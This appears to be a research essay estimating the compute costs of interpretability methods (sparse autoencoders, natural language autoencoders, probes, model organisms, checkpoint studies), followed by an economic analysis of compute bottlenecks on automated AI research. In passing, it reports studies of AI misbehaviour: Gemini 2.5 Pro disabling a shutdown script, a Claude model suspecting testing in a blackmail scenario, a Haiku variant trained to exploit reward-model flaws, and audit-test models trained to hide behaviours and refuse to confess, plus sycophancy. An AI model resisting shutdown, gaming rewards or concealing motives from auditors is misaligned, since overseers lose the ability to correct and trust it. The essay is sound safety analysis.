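Few outside groups had enough compute to train SAEs at every layer of a model, so Google DeepMind did it for its open Gemma models and released the SAEs. The first suite, Gemma Scope, has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. It covers every layer of two models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of a third. Training the suite used over 20% as much compute as training GPT-3, OpenAI's large 2020 model. By the 6ND rule, that is over 6×10^22 FLOP, or about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B.

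This is close to the hypothetical 16%, but it comes from training very many dictionaries, most of them small. By the formula, fitting one SAE with 131,000 entries on Gemma 2 9B over 8 billion tokens takes 4.5×10^19 FLOP, about a third of the small pretraining test. Running the model over the same text takes three times as much. A university group could therefore train one such SAE but would struggle to train the suite.

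These two costs determine whether researchers should store activations. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes (PiB) to disk so they could try new sparsity levels and retrain SAEs whenever they liked. They calculated that storing the data for 10 to 100 days usually costs less than a tenth as much as generating it again. But SAEs train so quickly that each one needed more than a gibibyte of data per second, and the team had to build shared servers so that many training jobs could read the same activations at once. Storage would save much less with the hypothetical ten-million-entry dictionaries. Running the model again for each of the 80 layers would add 1.6×10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the total compute, and a team might accept that to avoid storing 16 petabytes.

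Gemma Scope 2 came out in December 2025 and covers five newer models with between 270 million and 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind said making it involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training over a trillion parameters. Besides SAEs, it contains tools meant to show how a model computes something as well as what it represents. One of these, the transcoder, is built like an SAE, but it reads the input to a layer's MLP and predicts the MLP's output. This lets researchers follow a computation through the MLP from one dictionary entry to another. A transcoder takes about as much compute as an SAE with the same dictionary size.

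Some concepts are spread over several layers, and separate tools for each layer may show only parts of them. A crosscoder instead rebuilds the activations of several layers from one dictionary, and a cross-layer transcoder does the same for the outputs of several MLPs. In McDougall and colleagues' versions, each entry reads from one layer and can write to that layer and every later one. An 80-layer model therefore requires 80 × 81 / 2 = 3,240 decoder matrices instead of 80, so the compute needed grows with the square of the number of layers.

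With ten million entries for each layer of the hypothetical model, the encoders and decoders would have 3.3×10^14 weights. Training them in the ordinary way on 10^10 tokens would take 2×10^25 FLOP, over three times as much as training the model. Sparse kernels reduce compute far more here than with an ordinary SAE, because almost all the extra work is in the decoders. The remaining compute is mainly for the 80 encoders, which take 1.6×10^23 FLOP, so it grows roughly in line with the number of layers. McDougall and colleagues report the same pattern.

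Sparse kernels don't shrink the weights, which at two bytes each would fill over 8,000 chips with 80 GB of memory apiece before training began. The Google DeepMind team divided its decoder weights over many chips and kept few copies of them, because copies have to exchange large gradients after every step. It also started each multi-layer tool from single-layer SAEs it had already trained, leaving out entries that nearly repeated one from an earlier layer. Even so, it trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with up to a billion parameters. For the larger models, it trained crosscoders that cover just four layers.

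Anthropic and OpenAI have also trained SAEs on their own commercial models. Lieberum and colleagues note that by 2024 such work had normally covered a single layer. If the 30 million features Amodei mentioned formed one dictionary at one layer of the hypothetical model, training that dictionary on 10^10 tokens would take about 4×10^22 FLOP, or 0.6% of the model's training compute. That seems a better guide to the compute a company would use for a research project than the 16% for a full suite.

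### Explanations in plain language

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with written English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds one from two copies of the model under study. The first copy, the verbalizer, takes in an activation as if it were a word and writes a short description of it. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the activation from that description, and needs only the layers up to the one the activation came from. If the reconstructor rebuilds the activation well, the description presumably contains much of what was in it.

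Training has two stages:

1. Another language model summarises many snippets of text. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor learns the reverse. Without this stage, the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as an input.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each new activation, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each one. The reconstructor trains to reduce its error. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that led to small errors, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote at the start.

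The second stage for Gemma 3 27B raised the share of the activations' variance that the NLA could reproduce from 38% to 71%. It took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. At 10^18 FLOP per chip-hour, that is about 6×10^20 FLOP, as much as five small pretraining tests. The true figure is probably lower, because chips run inefficiently while a model generates text. If the hypothetical model needed the same number of steps, the second stage would take about 2×10^21 FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute for one ten-million-entry SAE.

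Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nevertheless warn that training may be prohibitively expensive at frontier scale. They trained NLAs for three Claude models but don't give the compute. The estimate above leaves out the first stage and covers only one layer, and the choice of layer can matter a lot. In one test, they used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained in an earlier study to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers. An NLA trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned those flaws as a known phenomenon. One trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model did not, though it often named specific biases. A thorough audit might therefore need several NLAs for different layers.

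Using an NLA takes far more compute than using an SAE. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which on the hypothetical model takes 10^14 FLOP, or 500 times as much as the forward pass that produced the activation. The encoder of a ten-million-entry SAE takes 2×10^11 FLOP to encode the same activation, and a probe takes 20,000 FLOP. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Explaining every token of 1,000 agent transcripts, each 200,000 tokens long, would take 2×10^22 FLOP, compared with about 10^20 FLOP to run the model over them.

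So researchers choose a few tokens to explain. To check whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected that it was being tested, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues explained 50 random tokens from each transcript. Doing this for 1,000 transcripts on the hypothetical model would take only 5×10^18 FLOP, but it can miss signs of suspicion. In a test of whether the model would blackmail an engineer, the explanations showed suspicion less often than the model's written words did, apparently because the relevant passage was a small part of a long response.

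The extra compute does seem to make the tools more useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents investigate why the altered Haiku 3.5 misbehaved. Agents with an NLA could find the cause without seeing the training data. Earlier tools hadn't reliably allowed this, and SAEs gave no reliable improvement. But NLA explanations often contain false statements about the text, such as quotations that don't appear in it, so researchers need other experiments to confirm what they find. More training also isn't always worthwhile. When the team retrained verbalizers to answer specific questions about activations, a simpler preparation that only taught the model to reproduce the preceding text often worked about as well and needed less compute.

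### Spreading the cost over many studies

A full suite of SAEs takes 10^24 FLOP, however many people use it. Spread over 1,000 studies, that adds 10^21 FLOP to each, about as much as eight small pretraining tests. Spread over 10,000 studies, it adds 10^20 FLOP to each, slightly less than one test. This is a good argument for public suites like Gemma Scope, which let people without large budgets work on SAEs.

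Whether researchers should train a suite on a new frontier model depends on what they would do otherwise. The hypothetical probe took 2×10^18 FLOP, so the suite takes as much compute as 480,000 probes, and one SAE at one layer takes as much as 7,000. Someone who already knows what to look for, and can collect examples of it, should train the probe. The SAE makes sense when nobody knows what to look for, or when there are thousands of things to look for.

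Researchers can also carry a tool from one version of a model to another. Companies first train a base model on general text and then fine-tune it into a chat assistant. McDougall and colleagues made the SAEs for the chat versions of Gemma 3 by fine-tuning the base model's SAEs on conversations, which was faster than training them from scratch. Earlier work at Google DeepMind had found that most dictionary entries survive the change from base model to chat model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also saw NLAs transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully. They usually train their frontier NLAs from an early snapshot, so the tool may be ready before the model is finished.

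Safety researchers often care most about what fine-tuning changed. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe an earlier study of the same kind of deliberately altered model, in which AI agents could uncover the model's hidden motive with an SAE trained on the model's own training data, but not with one trained on text that left out the relevant documents. An old SAE may therefore describe a new chat model well on average but lack a feature for the one concept that matters. The NLA did better on generic text, but it started as a copy of the altered model, so a researcher would have to train a new NLA, or at least test the old one, for each new model.

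A new base model is a bigger problem, because it represents concepts in its own way and the old dictionaries don't fit. Suppose a company trains a new base model every four months. With 4,000 chips, training and labelling the full suite of tools would take about two weeks, leaving three and a half months to use it. If human researchers complete 100 studies in that time, each study's share of that compute is 10^22 FLOP, far more than most of the experiments themselves use. If AI researchers complete 10,000, each study's share is 10^20 FLOP. Automation therefore makes compute-intensive tools more worthwhile, as long as the interval between models stays the same.

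That may change if AI speeds up both fields tenfold and a new base model arrives every twelve days, because the suite would still be in training when the next model came out. Training each suite on ten times as many chips would let it serve as many studies as before, but the company would need ten times as many suites per year.

The total would still be a fixed share of the compute the company uses for final training runs. Denain and Wu estimate that those runs took about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. At that share, a full suite for every model would take about 1.6% of research compute. The company as a whole could spare that much, but in the economic model where safety research gets a tenth as much compute as capabilities research, the suites would use about a sixth of safety's compute before anyone had run an experiment. A safety team would probably train tools on only a few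 layers instead.

### Whether researchers need trained tools

Researchers could save compute by doing without tools such as SAEs. Google DeepMind's interpretability team worked on SAEs for much of 2024 but gave them lower priority in 2025, because they hadn't proved useful enough to justify the effort. This was part of a wider move from reverse-engineering networks to "pragmatic" work on specific safety problems. The team had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. When Anthropic researchers wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4.5 from behaving differently in tests, SAEs did no better than simple steering vectors. The DeepMind team still thinks SAEs are good for discovering things that nobody thought to look for, and it later released Gemma Scope 2.

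Compute did affect which method the researchers tried first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Methods that look inside the model took a lot of compute to apply at that scale, so the researchers read the model's written reasoning and changed the prompt, which required no access to its activations. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over finishing the task, the model always complied.

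Other researchers now argue that a network's own neurons are readable enough without an SAE. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata estimates from early audits of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. Goodfire found similar results in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the hypothesis holds for those companies' unpublished designs.

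*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons steer open models about as well as trained methods do. Neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than probes, which are classifiers trained on labelled examples. Probes take so little compute to train that replacing them with neurons would save almost none. Neurons would save more compute by replacing SAEs as a way to discover concepts.

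Even this takes some compute, because the neurons also have to be labeled. If the hypothetical model has 40,000 neurons per layer, it has 3.2 million in all. Labeling them would take about 1.5×10^21 FLOP, which covers running the model over a billion tokens to find what activates each neuron, then having a model of the same size read 2,000 tokens about each one. That is as much compute as a dozen small pretraining tests, but several hundred times less than the full suite of SAEs.

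The Jacobian lens, another recent tool, also needs no dictionary. It uses one matrix per layer to show which words an activation is pushing the model towards. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that researchers get the matrix by averaging Jacobians, which are tables showing how much each number in one list changes when each number in another list changes. A backward pass gives one row of a Jacobian, so an exact calculation on the hypothetical model needs 10,000 backward passes for each prompt. With 1,000 prompts of 100 tokens each, this takes 2×10^20 FLOP, more than the small pretraining test uses.

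Anthropic's interpretability team has also changed direction. For years its main aim was to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact, which is what SAEs and cross-layer transcoders are for. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that the team now puts more weight on work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason given is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more. Another is that AI systems have caused real incidents whose causes need to be found. The update doesn't list cost as a reason.

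Running an NLA on a few hundred well-chosen tokens takes little enough compute to be practical for investigating an incident. For continuous monitoring, the compute needed to read each token matters more than the compute needed to train the tool. On the hypothetical model, a probe on every token adds almost nothing to the compute needed to run the model, a ten-million-entry SAE at one layer doubles it, and an NLA multiplies it by about 500. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accordingly rule out NLAs for reading every token a model produces during reinforcement learning, and suggest that SAEs or probes might be practical.

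## Finding interpretability work that trains the model under study

SAEs and natural language autoencoders don't change the model they explain, but other interpretability projects do change it, or need a second model that differs from it in a known way. Premise 4 of the argument, that many experiments need only forward passes, doesn't cover these other projects.

### Telling whether a fixed model is enough

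It helps to ask what comparison would settle the question. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a user who insists that 7 × 8 is 54. A researcher could ask several things about this:

- Does the model represent the claim as false while agreeing with it? A probe on the existing weights can test that.
- Which components make it agree? Activation patching can find them, again on the existing weights.
- When in training did it start agreeing with false claims? This takes earlier versions of the model, which the developer may have saved.
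- Would it still agree if the developer had left certain conversations out of the training data? Somebody has to train that model to find out.

Researchers can usually find out what a model represents by running it on different inputs, because its weights determine what it represents. To find out why training produced a behaviour, they have to ask how a model trained differently would behave, and usually nobody has trained that model.

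Researchers can sometimes predict the effect of training on a dataset without doing the training. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) average a model's activations over a candidate dataset and add the average to the model's activations while it runs. If the model then shows a bias, training on that data may well teach it the bias. Collecting the average takes a forward pass over the data, which uses a third of the compute needed to train on it, but confirming the prediction still requires training.

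Fine-tuning every weight of the hypothetical model (10^11 active parameters) on 10^8 tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 10^8 = 6×10^19 FLOP. That is as much compute as 30 probes, half the small pretraining test, or one part in 100,000 of the model's own training run. Many researchers instead freeze the original weights and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small set of added weights. This takes about 4×10^19 FLOP, because the backward pass no longer calculates changes to the frozen weights. LoRA saves more memory than compute. Updating every weight with the usual optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.6 TB here, which fills the memory of 20 chips. Training an adapter takes little more than the 200 GB for the frozen weights and some working space.

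### Models built to be interpretable

Ordinary networks are hard to interpret partly because each neuron connects to so many others. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models that a team at OpenAI trained to have few connections. After each training step, the team set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

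The models learned to predict Python code. The team wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and for each one deleted parts of the model until only the smallest working circuit was left. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from dense models (ones with ordinary, mostly non-zero weights) that predicted code equally well. The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. Another circuit tracks nested brackets by averaging over the preceding text, which suggested that it would make mistakes on very long lists. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

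Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable capability. A sparse equivalent of the hypothetical model would therefore take 6×10^26 to 6×10^27 FLOP to train. Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to reach the frontier, but would like to build some as capable as GPT-3. At the same ratio, training one of those would take 5 to 50 times as much compute as training the hypothetical model.

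The models they actually trained are much smaller. One with their usual dimensions has around 400 million weights, counting the zeros, and a single training pass over their 35 billion tokens of code would take about 8×10^19 FLOP, less than the small pretraining test. Once someone has released such a model, others can study it without training anything. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had AI agents explain neurons in sparse models. Gao and colleagues suspect that automated interpretability is held back by a lack of simple units like these for describing a computation. If they're right, agents that can run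 many low-compute experiments would still need models with such units, which take a lot of compute to train.

### Models with known hidden behaviours

Researchers can't score a method for finding hidden behaviours unless they know what is hidden, so they train "model organisms", models with a behaviour put there on purpose. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 of them from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*. Each has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The team trained adapters on either 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, or 40,000 documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess to the behaviour.

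If each conversation or document had 1,000 tokens, training all the behaviours into the models took about 1.8×10^20 FLOP, as much as one and a half small pretraining tests. This estimate excludes generating the data and training the models not to confess. An AI investigator then examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, writing 25,000 tokens each time. Even if the investigator were as large as the hypothetical model, generating those tokens would take only about 6×10^19 FLOP.

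With ordinary chat alone, the investigator found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, which had another model write many varied texts for the target to continue, raised this to 58%. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models trained on documents, but on average they made the investigator slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to confess. Across all tools, the success rate averaged 51% on the easiest type of model and 22% on the hardest. Since the developer of a real model wouldn't know which type it resembled, a fair test needs many models trained in different ways.

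### Checkpoints saved during training

Researchers can use checkpoints to find out when a behaviour appeared, without training a new model. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) does this for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Researchers had often blamed preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse responses, because people tend to prefer flattering answers. The team used three benchmarks to test three open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, after each major stage of training.

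Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. Supervised fine-tuning raised social flattery by 27 to 35 percentage points on one benchmark, but on another it made the models 8 to 18 points less likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected.

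Collecting 20,000 answers of 500 tokens from each of four checkpoints of the hypothetical model would take 8×10^18 FLOP, a fifteenth of the compute for the small pretraining test. Yang and colleagues also looked for the training data responsible for sycophancy by finding a direction in the activations associated with it and measuring how strongly each dataset activated that direction. The highest-scoring datasets all came from supervised fine-tuning, but the team describes this as suggestive, not proof of cause. Processing a billion tokens of training data this way would take 2×10^20 FLOP on the hypothetical model.

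Following individual features through training takes much more compute. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) trained crosscoders on two or three checkpoints of Pythia-1B at a time, so that one dictionary described them all. Some features changed from detecting particular tokens to detecting grammatical categories, even after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. Training a ten-million-entry crosscoder on one layer of three checkpoints of the hypothetical model would take about 4×10^22 FLOP for 10^10 tokens, enough for 350 small pretraining tests.

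### Retraining to find a cause

To show that some data caused a behaviour, a researcher has to change the data and train again. Ai2, the institute that publishes the open Olmo models, described in September 2026 how Goodfire had done this. Preference training had made Olmo more capable but more willing to comply with harmful requests, for example when a user presented them as fiction. Goodfire traced part of the problem to examples in which the preferred response complied and the rejected one did not. It then trained on altered data to see whether this reduced the problem and preserved the capability gains.

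*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), the paper behind this work, compared the base model with the versions before and after preference training. It found that preference training had weakened the model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around its safeguards. For sycophancy, a checkpoint comparison largely ruled out preference training as the cause. Neither comparison could show which training examples were responsible.

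Suppose the hypothetical model's preference data has 200,000 pairs of responses, with 1,000 tokens in each response. Training on them by direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method that also runs a frozen copy of the model for reference, takes about 8ND, or 3.2×10^20 FLOP. Retraining once for each pair, with that pair left out, would take ten times as much compute as the model's whole training run. That's why Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* starts by predicting which behaviours the data will strengthen. The prediction can also reveal behaviours nobody would have tested for. In Olmo, it revealed a growing willingness to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

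For the hypothetical model, the work described here compares with the small pretraining test as follows:

| Work | FLOP | Relative to the small pretraining test |
|---|---|---|
| Testing behaviour at four checkpoints | 8×10^18 | 1/15 |
| One fine-tune on 10^8 tokens | 6×10^19 | 1/2 |
| Repeating preference training once | 3.2×10^20 | 2.7 |
| 56 fine-tunes on 10^8 tokens each | 3.4×10^21 | 28 |
| Crosscoder on three checkpoints, one layer | 4×10^22 | 350 |
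| Repeating the last tenth of the training run | 6×10^23 | 5,000 |
| Repeating the whole training run | 6×10^24 | 50,000 |
| Training a weight-sparse equivalent | 6×10^26 to 6×10^27 | 5 to 50 million |

### Whether the cheap questions are the useful ones

One objection to counting all those probes that need little compute is that they don't tell developers which training would produce a safe model, which is what developers most need to know because they decide how to train it. If a model deceives its users, a probe may show this, but the developer also has to know where the deception came from and whether a different dataset would have prevented it. On this view, automation would mostly speed up the less useful half of the field. Lindsey describes new priorities for Anthropic's interpretability team, which wants to anticipate how training will shape alignment.

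I think interpretability work that takes little compute can still be very useful. Whether a model is deceiving someone right now matters a great deal, and researchers can study it without changing the model's weights. Lindsey also notes that investigations of real incidents often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted. But low-compute tools depend to some extent on compute-heavy ones, because a detector of hidden motives is hard to trust until someone has tested it on models with known hidden motives. A few large experiments can also account for most of the compute used. A thousand probes on the hypothetical model take 2×10^21 FLOP, while repeating the last tenth of its training run once takes 300 times as much.

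Fine-tuning takes far less compute than pretraining, by a factor of 100,000 in the example above, although AI researchers who ran 10,000 such fine-tunes would use a tenth as much compute as the original training run. It's less clear whether a fine-tune this small produces the right kind of model. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 models with about a billion parameters each to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted the methods so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

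The models differed greatly in how hard they were to interpret, depending on the training method. In the more realistic method, the team added the quirk to the data for Olmo's original preference training and reran that whole stage. The resulting models were usually among the hardest to interpret, so a tool that does well on ordinary fine-tunes may do badly on a model that picked up its behaviour during normal training. Sheshadri and colleagues give a similar warning about their own models.

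Szablewski and colleagues found a way to make hard test cases with less compute. They used DPO to give one model the quirk, then trained a different model on the first model's answers. An investigator using activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations, found the quirk in only 6% of tests on these second models, compared with 11% for the realistic method. These models are useful test cases, but they may be hard to interpret in different ways from a naturally deceptive model. The team also tested only preference training, and it expects quirks learned earlier in training to be harder to find.

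Researchers could also study small models in place of large ones. Training a model with 10^9 parameters with and without some data takes two small pretraining runs, the same compute a capabilities researcher would use to compare two datasets, so interpretability has no compute advantage in that experiment. Interpretability researchers would also face the same problem as capabilities researchers, which is that results from small models may not hold for large ones.

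The evidence that findings carry over from one model to another is mixed. Gao and colleagues' long-list attack worked on dense models as well as sparse ones, and they think it plausible that the same circuit patterns appear at every scale, but their models and tasks were small. Szablewski and colleagues repeated their tests on Gemma models of about the same size as the Olmo ones, and for some quirks the ranking of training methods changed. They think both models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviours. In Yang and colleagues' study, all three models were sycophantic before preference training, but the later stages made one of them 11 points less likely to give in to objections and another 7 points more likely. Since models of similar size can change in opposite directions, it is risky to draw conclusions about a frontier model from a small one, which is more useful for finding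 hypotheses to test.

The last reply, that laboratories already save checkpoints, is the strongest for questions about when a behaviour appeared. A hundred copies of the hypothetical model's weights take up 20 TB, little more than the activations from one probe experiment stored at every layer. Researchers outside the laboratories have fewer options. Goodfire needed Olmo's data and training recipes as well as its checkpoints, and one of Yang and colleagues' three models, though open, starts from a base model whose pretraining data is secret.

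Saved checkpoints also come from a single training run. They can narrow the cause of a behaviour down to a stage of training, but they don't include the model that different data would have produced. A laboratory can make that model by resuming from a checkpoint and changing the data that follows, so it only has to train on the remaining tokens. If the behaviour began halfway through the hypothetical model's training, one comparison would still take 3×10^24 FLOP.

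## Judging how far compute limits automated research

Researchers who are short of compute can think longer before each run, design better tests and stop unpromising runs early. If these methods largely make up for the shortage, capabilities research can still speed up a lot once AI systems make labour abundant. Interpretability research can stall too, despite its smaller experiments, if the methods work badly.

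### A production function for research

Economists have a standard formula for an output that needs two inputs, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. For research it reads

Y = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of progress, K is experiment compute and L is research labour, human or AI, each measured in units that make it equal 1 today. In these units, 1% more compute raises today's pace by about α%, where α is the compute share. An extra 1% of either compute or labour raises the pace by about half a percent when α = 0.5.

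The exponent ρ controls how easily labour can replace compute. Economists usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ), instead. If compute gets 1% cheaper relative to labour, a company that minimises its costs will use about σ% more compute per worker. At ρ = 1 the two inputs are interchangeable. At ρ = 0, σ is 1 and the formula becomes the simpler Cobb-Douglas form, Y = K^α L^(1−α), in which extra labour always helps but each addition helps less. Below zero the inputs are complements, and if compute is fixed, extra labour can raise progress only up to a ceiling.

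To find the ceiling, hold compute at K = 1:

Y = [α + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows, so Y approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ) however much labour is added. With α = 0.5 and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 6 times today's pace. With ρ = −0.2, it is 2^5, or 32 times. Lowering the compute share α from 0.5 to 0.2 would raise the ceiling at ρ = −0.4 from about 6 to about 56 times today's pace.

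With α = 0.5 and compute fixed, the pace of progress relative to today's would be:

| Labour relative to today | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 100 times | 3.9 | 6.0 | 10 |
| 1,000 times | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 times | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| Unlimited | 5.7 | 32 | no ceiling |

The columns barely differ at ten times today's labour and differ substantially only after a very large increase, so ρ is hard to measure before research is heavily automated. A field also becomes compute-bound gradually. At ρ = −0.4, once labour has grown a hundredfold, 1% more compute raises the pace of research by 0.86%, while 1% more labour raises it by only 0.14%.

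### Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck

Epoch AI used this formula to argue that a shortage of compute would soon stop a software intelligence explosion. How soon depends on ρ, and Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research, so it looked at the rest of the economy. Oberfield and Raval estimated in 2014 that σ between labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which puts ρ at about −0.4. Epoch AI concluded that the explosion would end before software became ten times as efficient.

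Forethought, which quotes this argument to answer it, isn't sure where the tenfold figure comes from and reconstructs it from the ceiling of 6. That ceiling limits how fast progress goes, not how far, so the reconstruction also assumes that ideas get harder to find, with each improvement taking more experiments than the last. Once researchers have made their experiments as efficient as they can, a fixed supply of compute produces less and less progress.

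Manufacturing isn't an extreme case. Forethought reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15. With α = 0.5, those estimates imply ceilings between about 2 and 100.

### Replies that apply to any field

Several of Forethought's replies are about the estimates themselves, so they apply as much to interpretability as to capabilities research. Economists usually estimate ρ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by a factor of about two. Automation could raise that ratio by a factor of thousands, and nobody has tested the formula over that range.

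Those estimates also describe what happens when a factory hires more people, so they can't show the effect of making its workers cleverer or faster at thinking. A survey that Forethought cites asked about ability instead, though it only collected guesses from eight AI researchers. They estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was six times.

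Forethought also points out that ρ seems to rise when economists measure it over longer periods, and that the Cobb-Douglas form, with ρ = 0, fits long-run growth well. The economist Charles Jones has suggested that this is because extra workers have to wait for machines in the short run, but over the years companies invent ways of working that suit the labour they have. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in days or weeks. This is plausible for paperwork and code, but less clear for choosing experiments, because learning which ones can safely be skipped may itself take experiments.

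These replies weaken the case for ρ = −0.4, but they don't supply another value. For that, Forethought relies on facts about AI research.

### Replies that depend on capabilities research

Most importantly, capabilities research reduces the compute its own experiments need. If a new algorithm trains an equally capable model with half the compute, researchers can then run twice as many experiments at that level of capability. K in the formula should then be the number of experiments, which grows even when the supply of chips doesn't.

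Interpretability benefits much less from this loop, because finding a circuit doesn't reduce the compute needed for the next forward pass. Interpretability researchers can invent methods that use less compute, as they did with attribution patching, and they benefit when someone else makes a model run on less compute. But if companies use better algorithms to build more capable models instead of smaller ones, the model researchers most need to explain stays as large as before.

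A sceptic can answer that progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, such as those that use 1% of a company's compute. Better algorithms don't raise that number, because companies also use them to get more out of their largest runs. Forethought replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. It also notes that over the past ten years, the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen sharply, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow down.

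Small experiments can identify methods that help large models, but they can also miss them. Muon, an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights), came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight chips, and companies later used it for frontier-scale models such as Kimi K2. By April 2026, AI agents had earned credit for four recent entries in that contest, so small-run capabilities research is already partly automated. Small tests were less informative about multi-query attention, which reduces the memory that attention needs. Epoch AI notes that researchers tested it in 2019 mainly on small models, where memory wasn't a problem and the benefit hardly showed. It became important only when models grew.

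The historical answer also has a weakness, because it depends on correct measurements of algorithmic progress. Epoch AI reports that nearly all the evidence points to fast progress, with the compute needed for a given capability falling severalfold each year, but that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate nearly tenfold. Much of the measured gain may also come from a few innovations that help mostly at large scale. In that case, some of the apparently steady discovery came from companies building larger models, and the shortage of near-frontier experiments could have slowed discovery without anyone noticing.

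Forethought's last argument of this kind is that AI can improve by several routes and needs only one that isn't short of compute. A CES function models research as limited by its weakest link. But if better scaffolding is enough, or models that generate useful data for their successors, researchers can switch to whichever route makes the best use of abundant labour. The same argument would apply in any field with several routes to its goal, but every route Forethought lists leads to more capable AI. Someone who needs to know which training data caused a behaviour has fewer ways to avoid training a second model.

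Forethought then infers ρ from the maximum speed-up in AI software progress that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could achieve. It finds a maximum below 10 times implausible and one below 30 times somewhat implausible, which puts ρ between −0.2 and 0 if α = 0.5. Forethought bases this judgement on talking to people in the field and thinking through what such researchers could do, such as running smaller tests and optimising every layer of the software. The judgement is an intuition about capabilities research, and Forethought admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

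Forethought says that in that range, the exact value of ρ makes little difference until labour has grown about 100,000-fold. This understates the effect of ρ, because at 1,000 times today's labour the pace is already three times higher at ρ = 0 than at ρ = −0.2. Even so, Forethought's overall estimate is a cautious 10 to 40% chance that AI systems could raise effective training compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

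### One dataset with two answers

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to replace the manufacturing estimate with one from AI companies. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their model, the quality of a company's algorithms, A, improves at the rate

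dA/dt = θ A^φ F(K, L)^λ

Here F is the CES function and θ sets the overall scale. The exponent λ is at most 1 and accounts for effort wasted when many people work in parallel. The exponent φ is above 1 if proportional improvements get easier as algorithms improve, and below 1 if they get harder.

If σ is below 1, compute limits F, and growth can run away only if φ is above 1. But if φ were above 1, human researchers alone would eventually produce runaway growth, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. If σ is above 1, growth can run away as long as φ + λ exceeds 1, which earlier research suggests is possible.

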